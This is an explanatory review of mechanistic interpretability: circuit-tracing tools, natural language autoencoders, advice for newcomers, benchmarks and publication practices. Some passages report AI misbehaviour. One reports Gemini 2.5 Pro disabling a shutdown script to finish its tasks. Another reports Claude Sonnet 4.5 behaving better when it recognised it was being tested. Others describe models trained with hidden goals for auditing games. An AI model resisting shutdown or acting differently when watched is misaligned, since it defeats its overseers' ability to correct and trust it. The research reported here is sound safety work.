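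The method replaces the MLPs with transcoders, which use only a small number of active features at a time. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs. Transcoders never imitate the MLPs perfectly. In Anthropic's original study, a model with cross-layer transcoders in place of its MLPs gave the same output as the real model only about half the time. When the library analyses a prompt, it therefore adds an "error node" to supply the difference wherever a transcoder's output differs from the MLP's.

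The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the input tokens, active features, error nodes and most likely output tokens. Its arrows show how strongly each of these contributes to the next. In the simplest case, with both features at the same token position, the strength of an arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* is

strength = aₛ · (dₛ · eₜ)

Here aₛ is the activation of *s*, dₛ is the direction it writes to the residual stream, and eₜ is the direction that *t* reads. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and the two directions have a dot product of 0.5, it contributes 2 to the later feature.

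A full graph is too large to read, so the library removes the less important parts. The original method takes the attention weights from the real run as given, so a graph can show that a head moved information from "Dallas" to the end of a sentence, but not why the head attended to "Dallas". In April 2026, Neuronpedia added a version from OpenMOSS that also traces attention.

### What other groups could replicate

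*The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, published in August 2025, is a joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and the interpretability company Goodfire. EleutherAI and Goodfire had written their own code for attribution graphs, so their results are more independent than those from the Anthropic fellows' library. By the time the review came out, visitors to Neuronpedia had made more than 7,000 graphs.

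Using small open-weight models, the groups reproduced many of Anthropic's findings. For the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 first activated features for Texas and then features that favour the answer "Austin". The graph also had direct paths from Dallas to Austin, so the model didn't rely only on the intermediate step of Texas.

Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, describes three tests of this graph:

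| Change to the features | New answer |
|---|---|
| Weaken "capital" | Texas |
| Weaken "Texas" | Albany |
| Add "California" | Sacramento |

The second result is especially informative because, without "Texas", the model still named a state capital, though the wrong one, as expected if the two steps are separate. Lin calls these results strong evidence but not proof, and the misleading tests on group multiplication support his caution.

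Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examines a task that researchers had already studied in GPT-2, continuing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. One feature was active only for years ending in numbers close to 11, and it suppressed smaller numbers and promoted larger ones. Another promoted large numbers whatever the year. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. The graph differed somewhat from the earlier study's findings, partly because its features responded to such narrow ranges of years. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these narrow ranges result from the way transcoders are trained.

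They found a similar problem with addition. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but the graphs contained features for particular combinations of inputs, like entries in a table. A transcoder can give the right output for every prompt and still split a regular structure into many unrelated pieces. Each graph also covers a single prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds in general.

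To compare transcoders, the groups used a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that a graph traces back to the input tokens:

replacement score = influence from tokens / (influence from tokens + influence from error nodes)

A replacement score of 0.7 means that 30% of the influence comes from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Four teams shared the training and testing of 11 designs. On 260 prompts for GPT-2 Small, cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher than per-layer ones, though not dramatically. Further training brought one model's predictions closer to GPT-2's but lowered its replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705, so matching the output more closely does not always make a model better for tracing circuits. In many graphs, Lindsey and colleagues could not trace the important steps because there were too many error nodes.

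The original method's inventors helped write the review, so it isn't an outside assessment, but it describes the failures in enough detail for others to work on them. In January 2026, Neuronpedia announced a version of the library by Hanna, Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and David Chanin that is no longer limited to a short list of supported models.

### Natural language autoencoders

A graph or a feature page still needs an expert to interpret it. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that produces ordinary text, and Neuronpedia hosted a public version. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model. The "verbalizer" turns an activation h into a written explanation, and the "reconstructor" turns the explanation back into an activation ĥ. They measure success by the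 fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E denotes the average over many activations. If guessing the average activation gives a squared error of 10 and the reconstruction gives 3, FVE is 0.7. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of texts written by Claude, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training to improve the reconstruction raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

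In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after a line ending in "grab it". The explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and reconstructed activations from both versions. When they added the difference to the model's activations, "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The edit worked only about half the time, but it is evidence that the explanation reflected a plan the model was using.

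Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test in which an AI agent had to discover a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a version of Claude. The agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new method and in less than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools. Anthropic advises looking for recurring themes in the explanations and confirming them by other means, because individual statements are often false. One explanation of the rhyme wrongly described the text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket".

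The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not the text is true or even readable. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much this matters, using Anthropic's code on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. One version learned from normal summaries and another from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in the finished explanations:

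| Starting summaries | FVE | Plausible claims |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two versions reconstructed activations almost equally well, although nearly everything the second one wrote was implausible. This is probably because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A version trained only on the part of each summary about the last word still reached an FVE of 0.67. The reconstructor could also have learned which false claims go with which kinds of text. The GPT-2 scoring method is less prone to that problem, because the model that predicts activations reads the explanation as ordinary English and was not trained together with the model that wrote it.

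The results are less damaging for large models. In Anthropic's evaluation of Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the theme of a text were plausible, compared with 24% of claims about details. The outside test used a small model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents. It also found some resistance to bad summaries. When every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, further training removed that sentence from all explanations. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* proposes a different training objective, but the full paper is still in preparation.

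Neuronpedia's first natural language autoencoders were two of Anthropic's open versions, one for Gemma 3 27B and one for Llama 3.3 70B. Each user can make 120 requests an hour, with up to 16 tokens per request. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) warn visitors that explanations can be false and ask for a reliable test that is hard to game.

Lin and Chanin also tried using the method to label features from ordinary sparse autoencoders. The verbalizer wrote reasonable labels for some features, although it wasn't trained to do this. They call the experiment very unscientific and don't know why it works. When they used the reconstructor to score existing labels, nearly all the scores were very bad. They invited readers to write up a proper study, and a volunteer, Francesco Zaffino, has begun comparing the two kinds of label.

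### A common engine

All these tools have to run models and read or change their activations. On 31 August 2026 Lin released interp-engine, which now does this for the whole site. It uses vLLM, a program for running language models quickly, and adds 34 standard points at which researchers can read or change activations. These points have the same names in every model, as in TransformerLens.

Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing: interp-engine* that the engine processes more than 40 times as much text per second as Hugging Face's standard library on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a large open-weight model. In a demonstration with the Jacobian lens, it was about seven times as fast. These are Lin's own measurements, and the gain probably varies between models. Higher speed lets the site host larger models and accept longer texts.

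Lin's team compared interp-engine's outputs for more than 50 models with those of Hugging Face's library and other interpretability software. The team also found errors in other programs this way and helped fix them. Anyone can rerun the checks. They matter more now than when the site used separate programs, because one mistake in interp-engine could affect several of the site's tools.

### Staff, money and partners

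Very few people run all this. Anthropic's announcement of the circuit tracer lists Lin as head of Neuronpedia and Curt Tigges as Decode's science lead and director. SAELens, which Chanin helps maintain, also belongs to Decode. A first grant from a fund close to effective altruism lasted three months, and Lin paid for servers from his own savings when the money ran low. The Long-Term Future Fund then paid for a year. The site now also lists Open Philanthropy, AISTOF, Manifund and Anthropic as supporters, but gives no amounts. Decode's donation page shows only one donor, Chanin.

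The public code and data are some protection if the money runs out or Lin leaves. Another group could set up its own copy, as researchers can already do for private models. That group would have to pay for the graphics processors that visitors now use for free, and links in existing papers would break unless someone kept the old addresses working. When Lin released the code, he admitted that the biggest risk was that the documentation would be too poor for others to use the code. He also expected his team to keep doing most of the work on new collaborations for some time.

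The site depends on laboratories for much of its new material. According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, researchers do the research and the site handles the displays, tools and hosting. Of the nine releases featured on the home page in October 2026, five came from Anthropic or its fellows, two from Google DeepMind, one from OpenMOSS, and one from Adam Karvonen and Can Rager. If Anthropic stopped releasing open versions of its methods, the site would lose its main source of new tools, and volunteers without the laboratory's computing power could replace only some of them.

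Anthropic's support also gives the site a reason to present the company's methods favourably, though there is little sign of this so far. Lin and Chanin put their warning about false explanations near the top of their announcement. The site also hosts AxBench, whose results count against sparse autoencoders, though autoencoder features make up much of the site's collection. Not all of its partners are AI laboratories. In October 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced a project with the MIT Media Lab.

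## How newcomers find problems and collaborators

Anyone can test a feature on Neuronpedia within minutes, but a research project also needs a good question and, usually, collaborators. Newcomers look for both on chat servers, in problem lists and in advice from experienced researchers. That advice changed in 2025, when Nanda stopped recommending several kinds of research that had drawn beginners into the field.

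### Chat servers, a reading group and hackathons

Nanda updated his guide for newcomers in September 2025. He suggests looking for collaborators online in the Open Source Mechanistic Interpretability Slack, the interpretability channel on EleutherAI's Discord and the Mechanistic Interpretability Discord. He tells readers to share their work there for feedback and to message anyone who shows interest.

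A Slack workspace suits people who already have code to discuss, such as users of SAELens. EleutherAI's server, which had more than 22,000 members by early 2023, is a good place to follow research. But according to comments on the post *Creating a Discord server for Mechanistic Interpretability Projects*, it was not meant for beginners' questions, and small interpretability projects were not forming there.

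That post announced the Mechanistic Interpretability Discord. Its founder, Victor, had noticed that 46 applicants to AI Safety Camp, a programme that forms teams around proposed projects, had ranked the same interpretability project first. Many people interested in such projects could not get a place, partly because too few people had proposed projects. Victor thought that anyone with basic computer science skills could contribute and learn the rest along the way. When Nanda's list of 200 problems came up in the comments, Victor replied that there were plenty of problems and interested people, but that a way to get those people working on the problems was missing.

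The server's best-established activity is a weekly reading group. The organisers invite the researchers who wrote each paper to join the discussion, and they publish recordings, according to the Mechanistic Interpretability Website's *Reading Group* page. The discussions give people without a supervisor a rare chance to question a researcher directly. Collaborations have also started in the group, according to the page, but it lists no examples.

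About three years after founding the server, Victor and a second organiser, Burny, asked for funding on Manifund. They had been running the server unpaid in their spare time, and reported that it had more than 3,000 members but had never been very active for its size. A year of full-time work by both would cost between $100,000 and $180,000, and part-time work between $18,000 and $40,000. The smallest useful sum was $500, mostly for computing. They wanted to lead projects, hold hackathons, and produce a newsletter and a wiki. Funding would also make them less likely to have to stop the reading group because of other jobs.

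Leading projects was the first item on their list, so the shortage that prompted the server seems to have lasted. Money may not be enough to fix it. The organisers admitted that people might not want to use the server, or that it might become busy without producing good research. The membership figure doesn't show whether either has happened, since joining takes a moment and some members may only want to read.

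Hackathons help newcomers by giving them a deadline and a team. The paper on successor heads continued a hackathon project, and Quirke and Barez thanked a hackathon organiser in their study of addition. Both papers took much more work than a weekend allows.

### Newer problem lists

By 2024 Nanda's list had become dated, and the interpretability team at Apollo Research published its own project ideas. The team had just finished several projects and had thought of more new ones than it could pursue. A year later came the review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues. The three lists differ mainly in who they can help:

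| | Nanda's list | Apollo Research's ideas | Sharkey and colleagues' review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Written by | One researcher | One team | 29 researchers |
| Most useful to | Beginners | People who already know the methods | Researchers choosing a direction |
| Typical entry | A question with a difficulty grade | An experiment or a rough idea | A problem for the whole field |

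Apollo's researchers put the proposer's name beside each idea and invited readers to get in touch, so newcomers had someone to ask about it. They warned that some ideas were vague and that not everyone on the team considered each one a priority.

One of the more precise ideas is to check whether sparse autoencoders trained on language models contain pairs of features that point in opposite directions. A feature's coefficient can't be negative, so one feature can represent only one side of a direction. If a model uses both sides, for example for "hot" and "cold", the autoencoder needs two features. Someone could start by downloading a published autoencoder and looking for pairs of unit-length feature directions with a dot product close to −1.

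Other ideas are far more ambitious. One is to write Python code for every rule researchers can find in a tiny language model, then compare how well the code and the model predict text. Another is to describe every feature and every connection between features in AlexNet, an early image classifier.

Several ideas on Apollo's list became projects within about a year, though the list may not have been the cause. One researcher suggested a tool for tracing a model's answer through transcoders, with a web interface that Neuronpedia might host. Another wanted public benchmarks for sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia's circuit tracer and SAEBench now provide these, but both came from experienced teams, and even a concrete idea can be too large for a beginner.

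The review by Sharkey and colleagues has 29 authors, from organizations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, EleutherAI and several universities. It covers improvements to the methods, ways to apply them, and social and political questions facing the field. Nanda is one of the 29, but he warns newcomers not to defer to the review too much. He describes it as separate sections by opinionated people who often disagreed. He recommends it as a quick way to learn what exists, but sends beginners elsewhere for their first project.

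### Nanda's guide of September 2025

Nanda's main advice is to learn the minimum and then start doing research. He divides the process into three stages and limits the first to a month, because he has seen people spend months reading papers without writing any code.

In that month, a newcomer should become fluent in linear algebra, write a small transformer from scratch and work through selected ARENA tutorials. Nanda considers four techniques essential: activation patching, linear probes, using a sparse autoencoder that someone else has trained, and finding the texts that most strongly activate a neuron or feature. Learners should be able to code each one on a simple model such as GPT-2 Small. They also need one software library, and he recommends TransformerLens for models with up to about 9 billion parameters and nnsight, which works directly with standard model code, for larger ones.

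One exercise combines several of these skills. The learner asks a language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them through GPT-2 Small, and averages the residual stream at a middle layer for each set. The difference is a steering vector:

v = average(h, happy prompts) − average(h, sad prompts)

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream and α sets the strength of the change. The learner adds v while the model writes new text, then has another language model rate how happy the text sounds. If the method works, the ratings go up. To claim that the method is useful, the learner would also have to compare it with asking the model for happy text. Nanda insists on such comparisons because many methods look good until someone tries the obvious alternative.

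In the second stage, beginners spend two to four weeks on small projects of one to five days each. Nanda considers finding good research ideas the slowest skill to learn, so he tells beginners to "cheat" by extending a published paper. They could test whether probes for true and false statements still work on a newer model, or use Neuronpedia's attribution graphs to form a hypothesis about Gemma 2 and test it by changing the prompt. They could also try to discover a secret word that researchers have trained a model to hide. He tells them not to worry about novelty or about finding the best project, since they will soon move on.

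In the third stage, projects grow through sprints of one or two weeks. Nanda gives unusually specific advice on when to stop:

| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| Two hours without learning anything in a small project | Try another approach |
| Two or three failed approaches | Feel free to choose another problem |
| More than five hours without learning anything in a larger project | Probably change the approach |
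| More than two days without learning anything | Seriously consider another project |
| End of a sprint | Move on unless the project looks truly promising |

These limits keep beginners from spending months on a bad first idea. They also favour questions that can be answered quickly. Nanda partly allows for this by letting people extend a project that is going well, but a beginner may find it hard to tell a slow project from a hopeless one.

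By this stage, people should also practise choosing their own problems. Nanda suggests writing down at least 20 ideas and rating each out of ten. A mentor rates the same list separately, and the two discuss the largest differences. This gives the newcomer feedback on 20 ideas in an afternoon, rather than on one idea after several months.

He considers a mentor a great advantage and was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting could make. Prominent researchers get too many requests, and his standard reply is that people should apply to his group at MATS. He recommends writing to a paper's first author instead of the famous last author, and asking for a conversation about a specific result before asking for supervision. The best introduction is public research that builds on that person's work.

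### Using language models to learn

Nanda tells newcomers to use language models throughout, because the models are already better at interpretability than a beginner. He recommends giving a model the relevant paper, explaining the idea back to it and asking for criticism. Since models tend to flatter, the learner should pretend someone else wrote the explanation. Giving one model's answer to another can expose invented claims.

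During tutorials, he lets learners use models as tutors but tells them not to copy the models' code, since the purpose is to learn. In research, he expects people to use AI coding tools heavily, but if AI wrote most of the code for a key experiment with little human checking, he recommends rewriting that code by hand before publishing. A bug in such code can produce a convincing graph, and a newcomer may not know what the right result should look like.

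He expected this part of the guide to go out of date quickly.

### From reverse engineering to practical tasks

The guide also lists research that Nanda considers past its peak. He no longer recommends explaining toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, as he did with modular addition. Researchers now know that such models are sometimes understandable, and he doubts that more detailed findings will apply to real models. Finding a circuit like the one for identifying indirect objects is no longer enough unless it reveals something deeper. He is also tired of small improvements to sparse autoencoders and of papers that merely apply them to another task.

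This advice steers beginners away from much of the work they used to do. Algorithmic problems had the most finished work in the first 98 rows of the tracker for Nanda's 2022 list. He still sees value in these topics as exercises, and says the warning matters only once people start choosing projects for their importance.

In December 2025 his team at Google DeepMind went further, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now aimed to solve problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across most kinds of work. The team asks researchers to choose a "North Star", which is a step towards that aim, and a "proxy task", which is a test on today's models to check their progress towards that step.

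In the main example, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests but had become good at recognising that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and worked better than sparse autoencoders. The vector itself may have caused some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind considers this unlikely here but says researchers must check for it.

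The team also drew on its own experience. It spent much of 2024 making autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features, but later concluded that it could not tell how useful these improvements were. It learned far more from practical tests, such as the one on detecting harmful requests.

Curiosity still has a place in this approach. Two researchers in the MATS programme, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, were using autoencoders to study why models invent facts when they came across features that seemed to indicate whether a model recognised a person or thing. To test this, they changed the features, which made the model invent answers about things it didn't know or decline simple questions it could normally answer. The team recommends that people who prefer to explore follow a question for about two weeks, then find a test that could prove their idea wrong.

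### Objections to the change

David Bau, an academic interpretability researcher, replied within days at a NeurIPS conference workshop. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the field to Venetian glassmaking around 1600. Craftsmen were already using their glass to make spectacles, which were very useful, and the telescope soon proved useful for spotting ships. Galileo had no practical reason to point one at Jupiter, but what he saw changed people's understanding of the universe. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance to learn what thinking is.

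A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he hoped to settle a debate about whether the Earth moves. Bau agreed and revised his essay. The revised example is closer to DeepMind's advice, because Galileo had a question and an observation that could answer it. Bau and DeepMind still disagree about whether the question needs a practical purpose.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues first that a method that works for unknown reasons may fail without warning on a different kind of AI. He also says that ambitious research does have clear tests. For example, researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanations and measure how much worse the model performs. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, which leaves plenty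 of room to measure progress.

Gao points to his team's recent work on models trained to have few connections. The circuit that identifies indirect objects in GPT-2 Small has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. His team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new models that were easier to understand instead of explaining an existing one. He hopes that a fully understood GPT-1 would help researchers build an understandable GPT-2.

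A commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even the answer to one question might depend on something hidden elsewhere in the network. Backup heads, which take over when researchers switch off other heads, make this a practical problem too. In the blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh makes the opposite complaint about the new approach, arguing that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a measurement.

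The Google DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should continue with basic science, though its members disagree about how many. It claims that the next person to enter the field will probably contribute more by working on a practical task. This is a judgement about how researchers currently divide their time, and the team admits it is hard to tell how crowded ambitious research is.

### What this means for a first project

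GPT-2 Small remains a good model for learning the methods. But Google DeepMind no longer considers it or toy models suitable for open-ended exploration, because a discovery may be a quirk of the model studied. Such projects now need a stronger reason, but work on Othello-GPT shows that they can still be worthwhile. The team cites that model's linear board representation as an example of what interpretability can discover.

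The new approach suits people with little money because the team recommends trying simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading a model's written reasoning. It used only these to study why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of tasks. The reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused the model. When the researchers told the model that shutdown took priority over all else, it always complied. Anyone with paid access to a model and a similar test environment could run this kind of experiment.

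Outsiders are at a disadvantage because they have less access to models. They can change the prompts of a closed model but can't steer its activations, and they don't see new models before release. The team also notes that some researchers at Anthropic succeed with months of unguided exploration. It attributes this partly to their early access to unfamiliar models and partly to their experience, and doesn't expect most readers to have either.

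Open models trained to have a secret are useful to outsiders because they provide a realistic problem with a known answer. In an auditing game, for example, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and ask other teams to find it. According to Nanda, teams using interpretability methods came first and third in the original game, and a team using methods that don't rely on the model's internals came second. A beginner therefore also has to show that looking inside the model helped.

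### AI agents that run experiments

Beginners increasingly share these tasks with AI agents, which are language models that can write code, run experiments and decide what to try next. Nanda wrote in his guide that basic agents could already solve some auditing games. In a companion to its December announcement, Google DeepMind recommended building such agents as a separate research area.

*Mechanist* (2026) comes closest to testing Nanda's first suggestion, replicating a paper. The researchers gave three AI systems, including their own, only the claim to be tested from each of 16 recent papers on nine topics, without the paper or its code. Human and AI judges scored how reliable each reproduction was, partly by whether the chosen methods suited the claim. The researchers' system scored about 9% to 13% higher than Claude Code running Opus 4.8, a general coding agent, and 31% to 38% higher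 than an older system called AI Scientist. The modest gap to Claude Code suggests that a newcomer can get much of the benefit from a standard tool. But a high quality rating doesn't mean that the agent reached the right conclusion, and the researchers were evaluating their own system.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* explains that an agent's conclusions are hard to check because they can vary considerably between runs and often nobody knows the true explanation. An agent may also repeat a published account from memory, as GPT-5 did with the circuit for identifying indirect objects. A beginner who asks an agent to replicate a famous result could therefore get the expected answer from an experiment that doesn't support it. Other groups are building more specialised tests, such as *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) for research with sparse autoencoders and *Can Language Model Agents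 be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) for circuits.

It is also unclear whether agents benefit from looking inside a model. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that current tools gave agents no clear gains. These tools included the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In Anthropic's test, however, natural language autoencoders helped an agent find a hidden motivation, although the agent still failed in most attempts.

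This makes Nanda's advice to rewrite important code by hand more valuable, but harder to follow when an agent can run a week's worth of experiments overnight. Agents may also make his advice on finding a mentor less effective. He recommended sending a potential mentor research that builds on their paper rather than a well-informed email, which he considered a weaker sign of interest now that a language model can write one. An agent can do much of that research too, so a newcomer may have to show which results they checked and why they believe them.

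## How results are published and checked

A newcomer's result usually appears first in a notebook and a forum post, whether or not an agent ran the experiments. Readers comment on it, and some results go on to a workshop and then a conference or journal, with different mistakes caught at each stage.

### From notebook to conference

Readers can rerun the code in a notebook to see whether they get the same numbers, but a bug in the code can give everyone the same wrong numbers. Comments can catch such errors quickly. A reader found a bug in Bloom's training code for sparse autoencoders within a day. But nobody has to comment, so a post without objections may not have been read carefully.

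Good comments are also hard to find later. Lan and colleagues note that replies get lost in Discord servers, and that forum posts and threads on X can disappear. One of their examples is a discussion on X about the study that trained autoencoders on random networks. Samuel Marks said in it that people had already done one such experiment at least three times.

Workshop reviewers are often the first people to agree to read a paper critically. The first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability was held in July 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna. According to the workshop's website (ICML, 2024), reviewers and researchers did not know each other's names, and papers could be four or eight pages long. Reviewers judged originality, technical strength and relevance. Researchers often put their controls and failed attempts in appendices, which could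 be any length but which reviewers did not have to read. Decisions came 25 days after the deadline, which left little time to rerun experiments.

These are the available figures for that workshop and for BlackboxNLP, the older workshop that published the follow-up on Othello-GPT:

| Workshop | Submitted | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | More than 140 | 93 | At most 66% |
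| BlackboxNLP 2025 | 99 | 54 | 55% |

The first submission count comes from NeurIPS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2025), the home page of the second workshop in the series. BlackboxNLP (2025) accepted 54 papers, including 26 extended abstracts. For the NeurIPS workshop, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* gives only the attendance, more than 600.

The workshops in the ICML and NeurIPS series are non-archival, so a paper presented there can still be submitted to a conference. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* won third prize at the 2024 workshop in Vienna and then appeared in the main proceedings of NeurIPS 2024. That workshop turned away papers that a conference had already accepted, but the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* invites them, along with unfinished work. Acceptance at the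 workshop is therefore a weaker sign that a result has been thoroughly checked than the word "accepted" suggests.

In its call for the NeurIPS event, Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) asked people who had written a paper in the field to review submissions. Such reviewers know the methods but may share the field's blind spots. Conference review has limits too. ICML accepted both conflicting explanations of group multiplication, and only a third team's experiments showed how they fitted together.

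### Rebuilding a laboratory's method

Lan and colleagues distinguish a replication, which repeats the same study, from a reproduction, which repeats it under different conditions. Outside researchers can rarely replicate Anthropic's main experiments because the Claude models are closed, but they can attempt a reproduction by rebuilding the method on an open-weight model. They have done this for attribution graphs, the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders, with mixed results.

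A failed replication on a small model is hard to interpret, because the original finding may be wrong, the model may lack the ability in question, or the volunteer may have made a mistake. A successful replication is more informative, since it suggests that the finding doesn't depend on one company's model. But the result may be less independent than it looks if both groups used the same code.

Lan and colleagues mention one organisation, Second Look Research, whose main aim is to produce open replications in this field. Most others check a laboratory's result only when they need the method themselves.

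### Results that look convincing

Rerunning an experiment doesn't help if its design is misleading. Researchers use the term "interpretability illusion" for an explanation that appears correct but fails a basic check.

One kind of illusion comes from testing on too narrow a set of texts. Friedman and colleagues (2024) studied simplified versions of models, which are easier to analyse than the originals, and described how explanations based on them can fail on unfamiliar data. The problem can occur even within a single task. Nikankin and colleagues scored the connections in a model by how much each one helped it answer correctly, and found that some scores were positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another. Anyone who used only one sample would have missed this instability and been too confident in the result.

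Another kind comes from patches that work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, which Lange, Makelov and Nanda described in a 2023 forum post. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the answer is "Mary" and −1 if it is "John", but no later component reads it. The second can change the answer but is 0 in both runs. Patching either number alone has no effect. Now suppose a researcher patches along the direction halfway between them, v = (1, 1)/√2:

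x′ = x_corrupted + (v · x_clean − v · x_corrupted) v

With x_clean = (1, 0) and x_corrupted = (−1, 0), the result is x′ = (0, 1). The second number is now active and pushes the answer towards "Mary". The researcher might conclude that the model stores the name along v, although the model never uses that direction on ordinary text. Patching the two numbers separately would reveal the problem here, but in a real model, with hundreds of dimensions, it is much harder to know how to divide the direction.

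A circuit's score can also depend on how researchers remove everything outside it. The circuit for indirect objects kept 87% of the logit difference when Wang and colleagues replaced the other heads' activations with averages. According to Lan and colleagues, a commenter on a forum post later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other texts that should make no difference if the explanation is right. The circuit then recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, though the commenter was unsure how to interpret the numbers.

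The replacement text partly determines what the circuit is supposed to explain. If it swaps the roles of John and Mary, both names appear in both runs, and the circuit has to explain how the model chooses between them. If it contains a random name instead of Mary, a component may score well just for detecting that Mary is in the sentence.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Each paper can choose its own texts, replacements and scores, which makes it hard to tell whether a new method is better than an old one. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public benchmark that holds all three constant. It compares different kinds of method, whereas SAEBench compares sparse autoencoders with each other. MIB's final test data is private, so researchers upload their circuits or features to a leaderboard for scoring. The private sentences for the indirect-object task contain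 names and objects that the public ones don't.

The benchmark uses four open-weight models. The accuracies of the weakest and the largest show how much the choice of model limits the questions:

| Task | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the indirect object | 92% | 71% |
| Add numbers of up to two digits | 0% | 96% |
| Subtract them | 10% | 88% |
| Choose the colour of an object named in the prompt | 6% | 92% |
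| Answer easy school science questions | 3% | 93% |
| Answer harder ones | 3% | 79% |

GPT-2 Small, the community's favourite model, can do only one of these tasks. Mueller and colleagues chose the tasks in the first three rows because researchers had studied them extensively, and the others because they were less studied. Testing every new method on the same familiar task can favour methods that work well only on that task.

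One track of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. It measures faithfulness as

f = (LD_circuit − LD_empty) / (LD_model − LD_empty)

where LD is the logit difference and "empty" means that every component has been replaced. A method supplies circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. The first score, CPR, is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and rewards circuits that do the task well. The second, CMD, is the area between that curve and 1, and rewards circuits that behave like the whole model. Here is a made-up example with four sizes:

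| | f at 0% | f at 25% | f at 50% | f at 100% | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Method B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

At half size, Method B's circuit favors the right answer twice as strongly as the model does, perhaps because it leaves out heads that make that answer less likely. This improves the circuit's CPR but makes it a worse account of the model.

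The best methods either estimated each connection's effect from derivatives or trained a mask to select which connections to keep. The derivative approach, attribution patching, takes much less compute than patching every connection separately. Integrated gradients improves the estimate by averaging derivatives at several points between the two inputs.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition that invited other researchers to work on the benchmark. The first four columns of scores below are CMD. The last column is for a model trained to contain a known circuit, and shows the probability that a method ranks a connection from that circuit above one from outside it. A higher probability is better, and 0.5 is what guessing would give.

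| Method | GPT-2 Small, indirect object | Qwen 2.5, indirect object | Llama 3.1, indirect object | Llama 3.1, object colours | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Attribution with averages | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Attribution with altered prompts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| The same, with integrated gradients on inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
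| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |
| Brunello and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.57 | – | – | – |

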